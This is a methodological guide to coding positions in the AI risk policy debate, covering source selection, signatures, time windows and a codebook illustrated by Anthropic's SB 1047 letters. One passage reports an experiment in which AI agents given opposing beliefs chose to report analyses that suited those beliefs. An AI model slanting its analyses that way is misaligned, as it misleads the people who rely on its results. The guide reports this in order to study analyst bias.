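# How to Code Actors' Positions in the AI Risk Policy Debate Reliably

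## What a coded position is, and how the analyst's expectations can shape it

Coding an actor's position means turning what a person or organisation says and does about a policy into a record that others can count, compare and check. Political scientists have long done this with party manifestos and votes in parliament. In the AI risk debate, analysts code positions to sort companies, officials, scholars and advocacy groups by what they want governments to do: license the largest AI models, ban certain uses, halt development, or leave the industry alone. They usually present the results as a map that groups these actors into camps.

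Published maps of the debate differ in the number of camps and the boundaries between them. Some of these differences arise because the debate itself differs between Washington and Brussels, and the rest come from decisions the analysts made before they read anything.

### Three maps of one debate

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) divides the debate into three groups. Existential-risk proponents warn that AI more capable than people could wipe out humanity. Accelerationists want to develop AI as fast as possible and regard regulation as a threat. Critical AI scholars draw attention to present harms such as surveillance and racial bias. The paper examines one text from each group: a 2025 problem statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a 2023 manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and the 2022 research philosophy of the Distributed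 AI Research Institute (DAIR). It applies the same questions to each text, about the future it describes, the social order and values behind it, the role of science, and whether people can still steer the outcome.

Oldenburg and Papyshev say openly that they chose the three groups beforehand, because the groups assess risk differently. Reading the three texts therefore could not have shown that there are really two groups, or five. It could have contradicted their description of each group, but the design leaves little room for that either. They set out to investigate how the groups "construct AI's future as inevitable", and their main finding is that all three treat it as largely predetermined. DAIR openly rejects determinism, but Oldenburg and Papyshev count it as determinist because it expects technology to reproduce existing inequalities unless people organise against that. On an ordinary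 reading, a warning that things will go badly unless people act is a claim about human agency. It is hard to think of a campaigning text that would not count as determinist by this standard.

Wang (2024), in *Game changer*, arrived at a different division using US congressional testimony and AI manifestos from 2023. Wang fixed the country, the year and the two kinds of document, then used a qualitative reading of topics and semantic network analysis (which links terms that occur together) to identify the main parties and their arguments. Several "pro-tech" groups, which stress innovation and economic benefits, faced several "pro-rights" groups, which put human rights and safety first. This design left more room for findings the analyst did not expect, since a third side could have turned up in the testimony. The choice of documents still limits who can appear, because congressional committees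 invite their witnesses and many actors never publish a manifesto.

In *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks*, Fenner (2026) examined how civil society organisations argued over the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Fenner reconstructs the arguments of two very active organisations that exemplify a split between traditional digital-rights groups, for which fundamental rights are the most pressing issue, and newer, US-based groups that work only on AI and press mainly for measures against existential and systemic risks. An earlier conference abstract by Fenner, with the same title, reports this split as the result of a systematic analysis of policy and campaign documents. An analysis of a broad set of documents could have found civil society divided along some other line, or hardly divided at all, but a study of two organisations picked to stand for two sides could not.

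The maps disagree about whether human rights and safety belong in the same camp. Wang puts both concerns on the pro-rights side, while Fenner separates them, as do Oldenburg and Papyshev in one of their divisions. All of these maps could be right. A digital-rights group and an existential-risk group may both want governments to bind AI companies by law but disagree about which harms the law should address first. A camp's membership therefore isn't defined until the analyst specifies which question its members agree on.

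### The terms

An *actor* is a person or organisation whose position the analyst codes. In *Discourse Network Analysis*, Leifeld (2017) advises choosing between persons and organisations before the analysis starts. Oldenburg and Papyshev mix the two. MIRI and DAIR are organisations, while Andreessen is an investor whom they use to represent a movement with few formal organisations.

A *statement* is a passage in which an identifiable actor takes a view on one policy question. Leifeld records each statement as four entries: the actor, the concept (the policy question or claim at issue), whether the actor agrees or disagrees with it, and the date. Without the agreement entry, the coding would link an industry lobby and a civil-rights group that both talked about liability for AI harms, even though one may be demanding such liability and the other opposing it.

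A *position* is what an actor supports or opposes on a stated question at a stated time. *Salience* is how much the actor talks about a question, whatever its view. Benoit and Laver point out in *Measuring issue salience for political parties using LLMs* that an analyst can normally measure a party's position on one issue without regard to its positions on others. Salience, however, is relative. If the analyst treats it as a share of a fixed amount of attention, adding an issue to the list changes the shares of all the others.

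Suppose a researcher thinks that advanced AI will probably kill most people. The researcher has written forty posts about that danger and one opposing a bill to license large AI models, arguing that the biggest companies would soon control the licensing office. The researcher's position on the bill is opposition, and the bill's salience is low because only one of the forty-one posts is about it. The expectation of catastrophe is a prediction, and an analyst can't infer a position on the bill from it alone. A trade association that attacks the same bill in every submission and never mentions catastrophe has the same position as the researcher, though the two have little else in common.

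Coders can easily mistake predictions for positions in this debate because people argue about predictions so much. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk made on the Lex Fridman podcast, traces the disagreements mainly to differing forecasts, causal models and ideas of intelligence and control, and much less to moral conflict. A coder who codes forecasts as policy positions will record what actors expect to happen instead of which policies they support.

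Analysts can similarly mistake a difference in salience for a difference in position. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) separates an "AI-Ethics community" from an "AI-Safety community" by whether people focus mainly on immediate impacts or on existential threats, and notes that their concerns partly overlap. Fenner's two kinds of organisation also differ over which problem is most pressing. Neither contrast implies that the two sides would disagree about any given clause of a law.

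A *faction* is a group of actors who agree with one another across several questions more than they agree with outsiders. An analyst needs at least two members and more than one question to show that a faction exists. Oldenburg and Papyshev use one text per group, and Fenner's 2026 paper uses one organisation per side, so neither design can measure agreement inside a group.

*Reliability* is the degree to which repeated or independent coding gives the same result, and *validity* is the degree to which the codes measure what the analyst says they measure. Expectations that coders share can raise reliability while lowering validity. For example, if two coders both believe that anyone who fears extinction wants strict laws, both may wrongly code the invented researcher as a supporter of the licensing bill, and their agreement would hide the error.

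Validity also depends on how much the analyst claims. Benoit and Laver warn that politicians' words and deeds may be strategic misrepresentations, and *Why They Disagree* covers only the reasoning that speakers express, which may differ from their private views. A map of public positions can be valid and still be a poor guide to what a company asks of legislators in private.

### Where expectations enter

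An expectation can decide the result at six points.

1. The analyst chooses the actors. Someone who expects three camps will look for a prominent member of each, and will find three. A company that funds safety research while lobbying against safety bills fits none of them neatly and may never reach the data.

2. The analyst chooses the texts. Lowe, Benoit and colleagues (2011) list mass surveys, expert surveys, political texts, roll-call votes and bill sponsorship among the sources for positions, and one actor may come out differently in each. Manifestos tend to exaggerate distance because their writers want a sharp contrast. Subject matter counts too. DAIR's text deals with how to conduct research, down to paying the people who take part, and MIRI's with stopping a dangerous technology, so some of the contrast between them may come from the documents' different purposes.

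3. The analyst chooses the questions. Leifeld notes that if coders record only the arguments for and against a single policy, two opposing coalitions appear "by design", whereas coding several policy instruments leaves room for more. A study that asks only whether actors are for or against regulating AI has settled on two sides in advance.

4. The coder reads ambiguous passages. "We support sensible safeguards" can pass for support when a rights group writes it and for a delaying tactic when an AI company does. If the coder knows the author, the code may record the author's reputation.

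5. The analyst sets the number of groups. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) first defines safety research and ethics research by their intellectual traditions, then uses those definitions in a large-scale analysis of the divide between them. Such a design can find the gap wide or narrow, but it cannot find a third field. According to *Measuring the Machine*, people sometimes treat work on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act on human values, as a third camp and sometimes as a part of one of the other two. Theory can supply the number as well: the Advocacy Coalition Framework, a theory of policy-making that Leifeld draws on, expects between two and five coalitions. Statistical tests for groups can check such assumptions, provided the data contain enough actors and questions.

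6. The analyst names the groups. *Measuring the Machine* adopts its two labels "for the sake of convenience", which is candid, but readers take names literally. "Pro-rights" hints that the other side is against rights, and "pro-tech" that its opponents dislike technology, though nobody may have coded either view.

### Evidence that expectations change results

Researchers have tested whether analysts' beliefs alter their findings, but mostly in statistical work rather than in the coding of texts. They usually give many teams the same data and the same question. Silberzahn and colleagues did this in 2018 with twenty-nine teams, which reached different conclusions. According to *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026), the differences came from how each team set up the problem, such as which control variables it considered relevant, and not from prior beliefs or expertise.

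In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 158 researchers, in 71 teams, stated their views on immigration law and then used the same survey data to estimate immigration's effect on public support for welfare programmes. Pro-immigration teams gave more positive estimates than anti-immigration teams, and five decisions about research design accounted for about two thirds of the difference.

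Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reran the analysis and found that the effect depended on a coding error that had excluded four teams whose results went against the hypothesis. Once they corrected the error, the effect was no longer statistically significant. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a newsletter post about their comment, reports that 81 reasonable alternative specifications gave no significant effect either. The variation in human analysts' results is well documented, but the role of their beliefs in it remains unproved.

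The evidence on AI analysts is stronger. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave each AI agent a short paragraph expressing one of two opposed beliefs. They told all the agents to analyse the data rigorously and asked for no particular result. On the same immigration question, agents given a pro-immigration belief tended to report positive effects, while those given an anti-immigration belief tended to report negative ones. The gap was 72% as large as the one among human teams. That comparison is much weaker if Auspurg and Brüderl are right about the human data, but the finding that the agents differed doesn't depend on it. A smaller gap remained when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with welfare attitudes.

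The agents logged every step, so the experiment also shows how the gap arose. In the first of ten rounds, the two sides had nearly identical results. The results diverged as the agents used earlier ones to decide what to try next, and the agents then tended to choose to report an analysis that suited their assigned belief. At one point, two agents found practically the same negative association. One treated it as evidence that immigration lowers support for welfare, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and then adjusted for them. A coder reading a hedged paragraph from an AI company faces much the same choice, though Miao and colleagues did not test the coding of texts, where the effect could be larger or smaller.

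People with PhD-level statistical training reviewed 40 of the finished reports without knowing which belief lay behind each. Three people reviewed each report, and 31 reports passed by majority. The reviewers agreed only weakly with one another, so a pass is limited evidence that an analysis is sound. Still, maps of positions are hard to check for the same reason, since every choice in the list above may be defensible and the reader sees only the choices that the analyst kept. Miao and colleagues propose asking how extreme a reported result is among those that other plausible analyses would have given. For a map of the AI debate, that would mean redrawing it with other defensible actors, questions and numbers of groups, and reporting which camps still appear.

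### Four families of method

In hand coding, people read passages and assign each one to a category in a codebook, the written set of questions, categories and decision rules. Because they interpret what they read, they can account for irony and context, but their existing beliefs about the speaker can also influence their coding.

In language-model coding, an AI model reads the texts, following written instructions. Benoit and Laver describe a procedure in which several models summarise a whole manifesto's content on an issue and then score the summary on a seven-point scale. Repeating the work costs little, but a model may have learned associations with well-known actors in training, and the analyst's instructions can add others.

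An analyst builds a discourse network from statements that people or models have already coded, linking two actors when they take the same side on the same concept. Dense clusters of links suggest factions. The network can only show agreement on concepts in the analyst's list.

Scaling places actors along a line, for instance from no regulation to strict control. *Extracting Policy Positions from Political Texts Using Words as Data* (Laver, Benoit and Garry, 2003) introduced a version that does this from the words in the actors' texts, without interpreting them. Expectations then enter when the analyst chooses the reference texts that anchor the line and when the analyst names the line.

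## Choosing the actors, the texts and the period

A list of well-known actors tends to contain the camps the analyst already expected. Universities, trade bodies and smaller firms also write to governments about AI, but such lists rarely include them because few people know what they want. Without them, a method for finding groups will very probably show clear gaps between the camps, even if the analyst codes every text correctly.

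### A rule for the list

The analyst should choose actors by a rule that someone else could apply and get the same names. "Every organisation that answered this consultation" and "everyone who testified to this committee in 2026" both meet that test. "The leading voices on AI safety" doesn't, because two analysts could list different people. The analyst should write the rule down before reading any of the texts, including the record, the dates and the exclusions.

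In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used a rule of this kind to study the evidence that people send to US regulators. They searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, for dockets, the files in which an agency collects public comments on a proposed rule or a request for information. They kept the 40 dockets, from ten agencies, that had a strong connection with AI and had led to a published government response. These dockets had 13,698 comments. The researchers filed freedom-of-information requests for the 146 comments that agencies had not published.

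Exclusions can change such a list as much as the selection rule does. Tran and colleagues dropped attachments of less than two pages, reasoning that these rarely contain much substance. This removed 10,452 comments, about 80% of them from individuals. They also removed near-identical campaign letters and files without usable text, which left 2,664 comments. These exclusions are reasonable in a study of cited evidence. But a map of positions drawn from the same comments would leave out most of the private citizens who wrote in, even though a short letter can oppose a rule as clearly as a long one.

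The analyst still has to choose which record to draw the actors from. Everyone registered as lobbying on a bill makes a good list, but US federal lobbying reports list the bill and not the side the lobbyist took, so the positions have to come from other texts. If a rule yields too many actors to code, the analyst can keep the benefit of the rule by sampling them at random rather than picking the interesting ones. If the rule misses an actor whom every reader will expect, the analyst can add it by hand, mark it as an addition, and draw the map with and without the additions to see whether any camp appears only because of them.

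### What each kind of source selects for

Every source has its own way of letting actors in, and it affects what the map will show.

| Source | Who gets in | What a map built on it tends to show |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation responses | Organisations with staff to write them, and people who heard about the consultation | Detailed views on the government's own questions |
| Legislative testimony | Witnesses whom a committee invites | The range of views the committee chose to hear |
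| Newspapers | People whom journalists quote | Prominent actors and sharp disagreements |
| Company blogs | The company alone | Positions the company is happy to publish |
| Social media | Individuals who post often | Personal views, and quick changes of mind |
| Open letters | People whom the organisers approach, and others who hear of the letter | Agreement on one text, with no record of who declined |

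Sources of the same kind can also differ in whose views they record. *Lost in Translation* (2025), which compares public consultations on AI in three countries, found that the mix of respondents varied significantly with the government's outreach, the design of the consultation and local concerns about AI. In Australia, individuals sent 36% of the responses and firms 23.7%. Of the 161 individuals, 47 were anonymous, so an analyst can't connect their views with anything else they said or did.

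Some consultation results are published in a form that cannot be coded by actor. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) summarises more than 60 submissions on its draft without identifying who wrote what, in keeping with the privacy terms of its feedback form. An analyst could code the submissions that some respondents published themselves, but those respondents are probably the ones who most wanted an audience.

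Company blogs have the opposite weakness, since everything in them has an author but the author picks the subjects. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) discussed a leaked draft bill by the AI company Anthropic that would have overridden much state law on AI. He judged it stronger in some ways than an existing federal proposal and weaker in others. A draft bill states a company's policy preferences about as exactly as the company can, and a sample of blog posts could easily miss it. Leaks are haphazard, though, and will make the companies they affect look less consistent than others. It is safer to code leaked texts under a separate label and check whether the company's place on the map depends on them.

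### One debate in three sources

A German study shows how much the choice of source can matter. Lemke, Trein and Varone (2024), in *Defining artificial intelligence as a policy problem*, examined how parties, interest groups, firms, scientists and ministries talked about AI around November 2018, when Germany adopted its national AI strategy. They gathered 356 speeches from the federal parliament, 817 comments from the government's consultation on the strategy, and 2,865 articles from two national newspapers. They found the speeches and articles by searching for the German term for artificial intelligence and for words beginning with "Algorithm", so they would have missed a speech about facial recognition that used neither.

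They then hand-coded statements in all the speeches and comments and in a random sample of 281 articles. For each statement, they recorded the speaker, the speaker's organisation, the type of organisation and the policy issue, such as health, labour or technology. They also recorded dates for the speeches and articles. This produced 6,421 statements, of which 3,762 came from the consultation, 2,081 from parliament and 578 from the newspapers. Lemke and colleagues drew a separate network for each source. If they had pooled the statements, the consultation would have supplied 59% of the data and the newspapers 9%, largely because they coded every comment but only one article in ten.

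The three sources contained different actors. Ministries appeared only in the newspapers. Firms, business associations and scientific organisations were prominent in the consultation, while citizen groups were less active there. In parliament, the opposition parties tended to raise the subjects they were already known for, such as the environment for the Greens and crime for the far-right AfD. Using the consultation alone would have missed the ministries and most of this party conflict.

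Lemke and colleagues also compared how prominent each issue was in each source with how prominent it was in the national strategy. They measured prominence by counting issue-related words in all 4,038 documents instead of using the hand-coded statements. A correlation of 1 would mean that prominence followed the same pattern across issues in a source as in the strategy. The correlation with the strategy was 0.9 for the consultation, 0.77 for the newspapers and 0.51 for parliament.

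An analyst who used only the consultation would therefore have seen a debate that closely matched the government's agenda. That match doesn't show that the government had listened well or that German actors broadly shared its priorities. The respondents were commenting on parts of the planned strategy, within a structure that the government had set, so some of the 0.9 came from the consultation's design. In parliament, where members could raise what they liked, the match was much weaker. The sources differed mainly in which issues got the most attention, and hardly at all in the breadth of the debate. Lemke and colleagues measured breadth with Shannon's H, which rises as attention spreads more evenly across issues, and got 2.31 for the consultation, 2.44 for the newspapers and 2.46 for parliament.

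These figures measure salience, not position. The study did not record whether speakers agreed or disagreed with anything, so it can't show that an actor took one side in the consultation and another in the press. But an analyst can only code a position on a question that the actor discusses. If labour gets little attention in a source, a map built on that source will miss disagreements over labour and may place two actors who disagree strongly about it side by side. Timing alone could also lower the correlations for the speeches and articles, which stretch over two years, whereas the consultation took place at about the same time as the strategy.

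Anyone mapping the debate from one source should name that source in the map's title, as in "positions in the 2018 consultation". It is better to code the same actors in at least two sources that select participants in different ways, draw a map from each, and report which actors' positions differ between the maps.

### What a signature shows

Signers of an open letter can hold very different positions, even though they seem easy to code because they have all agreed to the same words. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and concludes that it "is not a safe AI company". Its signers include Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and the leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns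 for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI. They also include Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement e/acc under the name Beff Jezos. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

Coders can't reliably infer a signer's policy camp from this list. The statement doesn't include a call for a law, a licence or a pause, so a signature doesn't show a position on any of them. People with opposite views on regulation could also agree with its claim that Anthropic has "lobbied for self-serving regulation". The Center for AI Safety complains that the company tried to weaken safety bills, but someone who dislikes regulation altogether could sign the same words. A signature also doesn't show whether the signer objects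 to anyone building self-improving AI or only to Anthropic doing so.

We have direct evidence of why people signed an earlier letter. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. For *Why They're Worried*, an MIT course paper, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signers, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a pause, and several doubted that a pause was even the right step. Most did not expect the catastrophe that parts of the letter describe. One signer, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". Many had signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. The sample is small and the respondents chose to reply, so we can't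 tell from it how common each reason was among the more than 50,000 signers. But a few clear cases are enough to show that a coder can't infer a signer's beliefs from the letter.

The safest code for a signature is "signed this letter on this date". The coder shouldn't credit each signer with every claim in the letter. A list of early signers also partly reflects whom the organisers approached. The Future of Life Institute, for example, personally contacted hundreds of researchers and industry figures before publication.

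Linking everyone who signed the same letter makes the problem much worse. A letter with *n* signers creates *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 signers produce 499,500 links, one of which would join Verdon to the head of PauseAI. Co-signatures can be evidence of factions only when the same people sign together repeatedly, on different questions and preferably for different organisers. The number of signatures also needs a date because it can change quickly. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reported about 430 signatures for the November statement on the evening after its release. Five days later, the center's own newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reported more than 1,000.

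### Who is speaking, and for whom

*The MisAnthropic Statement* lists people with their titles and employers. No one would read Steven Pinker's signature as Harvard's, but an analyst could easily read Soares's as MIRI's. The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), describes the center as a signer, although the list includes Hendrycks and not the center itself. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) displays organisations among its endorsers, including the American Federation of Teachers, the Future of Life Institute and Pause AI. To combine the two lists, an analyst needs a rule for when a person speaks for an organisation.

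A workable rule is to assign a statement to the organisation if it appears through an official channel or the speaker explicitly speaks for the organisation, and otherwise to the person. Coders should record both the person and the organisation every time, as Lemke and colleagues did, using the person's employer at the date of the statement. The analyst can then count either people or organisations without recoding the texts. If the study counts organisations, it must count three signers from the Future of Life Institute as one organisation.

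Trade associations need their own category, which Tran and colleagues gave them. An association's position may be a compromise that some members dislike, so coders shouldn't attribute it to a member that has said nothing itself. Doing so is less risky in Germany, where Lemke and colleagues describe a tradition in which umbrella associations bargain with the state and can largely guarantee that their members will accept the result. Even there, it is better to record membership in a separate column and test how the map changes when members are assigned the association's position.

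Counting duplicate texts as separate statements gives some actors too much weight. If 500 people send the same template letter, the coder should code the text once and attach all 500 names to it, because deleting the copies would drop the other 499 senders from the data. A company that submits a comment and then posts it on its blog has made one statement. Within a document, Lemke and colleagues counted an actor's references to the same issue only once, so that a repetitive style would not look like greater concern. They also adjusted for actors who get more chances to speak. Repetition on different dates can be evidence of salience, but it doesn't make a position stronger.

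An actor that takes no side in a source may have had no access to it, like the German ministries in parliament, or may have had access and not mentioned the question. It may also have discussed the question and declined to take a side. The coder should record these three cases separately and count only the last as neutral, because only then did the actor make a statement. Anyone who didn't sign a letter should be treated as missing data, since the list of signatories doesn't show who refused and who never saw the letter.

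### How long a window

An actor's position applies to a particular time, and positions in this debate can change quickly. On 9 September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly over the risk of human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that within six days the chief executives of frontier AI companies had called for a slowdown. A study that gave each company one position for all of 2026 would combine its positions from before and after that week. If a company opposed a slowdown in two statements in March and supported one in two statements in October, its average would be zero, the same as for a company that had been undecided all year.

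Very short windows are also a problem, because many actors will say nothing in them. A sensible compromise is to record the exact date of every statement and, before reading the texts, set the window boundaries at public events, such as the introduction of a bill or a vote on it. If an actor changes sides inside a window, the analyst should split the window for that actor rather than average the two positions. An analyst who carries an old position forward into a silent period is making an assumption and should mark it as one in the data.

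The mix of sources should also stay the same from one window to the next. If a company's spring texts are blog posts and its autumn texts are testimony, a difference in audience may look like a change in position.

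## Writing the codebook

A codebook breaks the question "where does this actor stand on AI?" into smaller questions that a coder can answer from a passage. A label such as "pro-safety" is a poor substitute for these questions, because actors who share it can want different laws. In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic asked California's legislators to make AI developers share liability for catastrophes and to drop a planned agency that would have set safety standards for those developers. A coder would have to decide which request matters more before marking the letter as pro-safety or anti-safety.

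A codebook needs to define even ordinary words. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, point out that one research project counts rallies in support of a person or issue as protests, while another excludes them. "Safety" is vaguer than "protest", and both sides in this debate use it to describe their own positions.

### Six questions in place of one label

Each question should name one measure that a government could adopt. These six cover much of the US debate:

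| Measure | Question for the coder | Easily confused with |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing | Should the law require developers to test their most powerful models for dangerous abilities before release? | Praise for voluntary testing |
| Licensing | Should a developer need a government licence to train or release such a model? | A duty to register or report |
| Liability | Should developers have to pay for serious harm that their models help to cause? | Fines for breaking a rule when no harm has occurred |
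| Federal preemption | Should federal law override state laws on AI? | A wish for national rules |
| Open weights | Should the law limit publication of the most powerful models' weights, the numbers needed to run a copy? | A company's choice to keep its own weights private |
| Halt to frontier training | Should governments stop the training of more powerful models, at least for a time? | A company's own pause |

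"Support" means support for the measure, whatever the actor's reasons. One actor may want federal law to override state laws because it hopes for a stricter national law, and another because it hopes for no rules at all. The analyst therefore can't treat the sum of the six answers as a safety score.

Coders choose one of five answers to each question:

- *Support*: the actor asks for the measure or says it is in favour.
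- *Oppose*: the actor asks for its rejection or says it is against.
- *Conditional*: the actor names a change that would alter its position, and the change has not happened.
- *Mixed*: the actor gives reasons for and against, and asks for neither outcome.
- *No position*: the actor raises the question and declines to take a side.

If the actor never raises the question, the coder leaves the answer blank.

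"Mixed" and "no position" each need a definition of their own, or coders will use them for anything difficult. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, found this problem in a codebook for news reports of political violence in Pakistan. Its "other" category was mainly for events that fitted nowhere else. An AI model that followed the codebook recognised only 42% of the reports that belonged there and put many of the rest under assassination. Tai and Li then stated when "other" applies and tightened the assassination entry. On reports they had not used for the revision, the model's F1 score for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a coder misses cases or adds false ones.)

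The *Codebook* for public comments on proposed US regulations has two more fields worth borrowing. The first, the direction of the complaint, separates commenters who think a rule moves policy in the wrong direction from those who think it does not go far enough. Without this field, a group that rejects an AI bill as too weak would get the same code as an investor who rejects it as too strict. The second field records the coder's certainty on a three-step scale from fairly certain to totally unclear. The *Codebook* also requires coders to judge a commenter's view of the proposed change, not of regulation in general, since someone who dislikes regulation will support a rule that repeals some.

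### A sample entry

Halterman and Keith recommend giving every category the same parts: a label, a one-sentence definition, clarifications of what belongs and what does not, and an example of each. This entry for liability follows their format and adds a rule for conditional answers. Both examples come from Anthropic's July letter.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Label | LIABILITY |
| Definition | The law should make the developer of a large AI model pay for serious harm that the model helps to cause, including harm done by someone else who uses it. |
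| Include | Calls for a new liability law. Calls to extend or clarify existing law so that developers bear more of the cost. Calls to shield developers from such claims, which count as *oppose*. |
| Exclude | Penalties for breaking a safety rule when no harm has occurred. Liability for users alone. Descriptions of current law. Forecasts of harm. |
| Conditional answers | Use *conditional* only if the actor says what would change its view. An "if" that describes how the liability would work is part of the proposal. |
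| Positive example | If a catastrophe occurs and a weak safety plan materially contributed to it, "the developer should also share liability". Code *support*. |
| Near miss | If a terrorist plans an attack on a laptop, courts would "(rightly) not hold the laptop manufacturer responsible". Do not code this sentence as *oppose*. |

A hurried coder would get the near miss wrong because the sentence rejects liability, but only for laptops. Anthropic goes on to argue that AI differs from a laptop because developers can train it to avoid destructive behaviour, so the passage as a whole favours liability. The positive example starts with "if", so a coder could mistake it for conditional support. The "if" sets out when a developer would have to pay, and Anthropic's support for the rule doesn't depend on it.

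The other questions also need near misses. On testing, Anthropic wanted the law to require a published safety plan but did not want the state to prescribe its contents. A coder could mistake this for support for mandatory testing, but in the same letter Anthropic objected to a legal standard for how much testing is enough. On preemption, CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), a coalition letter from California's chamber of commerce, called for "a national approach" to avoid fragmented rules. Anthropic wrote in August 2024 that the federal level might in theory be the best place to handle catastrophic risks, but that Congress was unlikely to act in time. Neither passage calls for Congress to override state laws, so neither counts as support for preemption.

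Examples also put in writing what a team would otherwise agree on in conversation. Tai and Li describe a codebook for statements about European summits. After several rounds of training, its original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Independent coders who worked from the published text reached about 0.43. The gap may partly reflect differences between the coders, but it suggests that some of the rules were never written down. Many studies don't publish a codebook. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the coding of earlier political science studies and had to reconstruct most of the codebooks from descriptions in the articles.

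### Two letters about one bill

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have imposed duties, including adopting written safety plans, on developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. On 23 July 2024, Anthropic sent the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee a letter about the bill, headed "Support if Amended". The company wrote that it "does not support SB 1047 in its current form". It listed the amendments it wanted, promised support if legislators made all of them, and said it "may or may not" support the bill if they made only some.

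The committee passed an amended bill on 15 August. According to Tech Policy Press, the amendments scrapped the planned new agency, narrowed the state's power to seek penalties before harm had occurred, and lowered the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". On 21 August, Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this". Anthropic set out pros and cons to inform his decision and did not ask him to sign.

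Observers coded the company differently. The trade press ran Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, and Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) also reported "cautious support". An online database listed Anthropic among the opponents. Either verdict can come from a careful reading, depending on the letter and the rules that the coder uses:

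| Rule set | 23 July letter | 21 August letter | What the data show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose | Oppose | Support | Anthropic changed sides in 29 days |
| Five answers | Conditional | Mixed | Anthropic was never on either side |
| Five answers, tied to bill version and date | Conditional, on the text of 3 July | Mixed, on the text of 19 August | Anthropic gave two views of two different texts |

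If the only categories are support and opposition, a coder going by the wording has to code the July letter's "not in its current form" as opposition and the August letter's "likely outweigh" as support. The coder could also follow the July letter's heading and code that letter as support, which would show no change in Anthropic's position. With five categories, the July letter is clearly conditional. The August letter is harder to code. Under the definitions above it is mixed, because Anthropic gave reasons on both sides and asked for neither outcome. If the codebook counted any overall judgement in favour as support, it would be support with low certainty. Both rules are defensible, so the analyst should choose one before coding, record which way a mixed statement leans, and check whether the map changes under the other rule.

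Adding the bill's version explains why the codes differ. In July, Anthropic said it might or might not support a bill with only some of its amendments. The committee produced such a bill, and Anthropic described the August text as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The text had moved towards Anthropic's suggested version, and nothing in the two letters shows that the company's preferences had changed.

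Neither of Anthropic's letters is about the final text of SB 1047. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* lists ten amendments, the last on 22 August, the day after the second letter. The Assembly passed the final text on 28 August, and Newsom vetoed it a month later. An analyst should carry the code from the second letter forward to that text only if the last changes don't touch anything Anthropic discussed. An unconditional position is safer to carry forward. CalChamber's coalition wrote on 23 August that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill, so one more amendment would hardly have changed the coalition's code.

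### Rules for conditional and changed positions

Legislative committees have their own rules for listing supporters and opponents, and these can differ within one legislature. Under the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Committee Policy on Letters of Support and Opposition* (2026), staff list "oppose unless amended" as opposition and leave "support if amended" off the list. The California State Senate's *Position Letters* (2020) gives the same rule for an earlier committee. The Senate Human Services Committee leaves out both kinds of letter. Suppose two companies ask for identical amendments, one under the heading "oppose unless amended" and the other under "support if amended." The privacy committee's analysis would list the first as an opponent and omit the second. An analyst who copies such lists will record more opposition than the letters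 contain, so it is better to code the content of the letters and ignore their headings.

Large datasets can also lose conditional positions when categories are merged. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Interest Group Positions on Legislation*, used AI models to extract 279,104 positions on US federal bills from lobbying reports. They began with four categories: support, oppose, amend and monitor. One of their models was much less accurate on "amend", so they combined "amend" and "monitor" into "engage", which holds 188,639 positions, about two thirds of the total. "Engage" doesn't distinguish an organisation that wants to change a bill from one that is only watching it. Some governments keep this distinction. Reinvent Albany (2026) notes in *Other States Show Whether Lobbyists Support or Oppose Bills* that Colorado requires lobbyists' clients to report whether they are supporting,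 opposing, amending or monitoring a bill.

Kim and colleagues also excluded cases with several or conflicting labels, so that each group had a single position on each bill. That suits a study of broad patterns across thousands of bills, but in a study of one bill it could remove the actors who negotiated over the text. Coders should keep the finer categories and leave any merging to the analyst, who can undo it. They should also leave the merging of questions to the analyst, since it can change the links in a discourse network.

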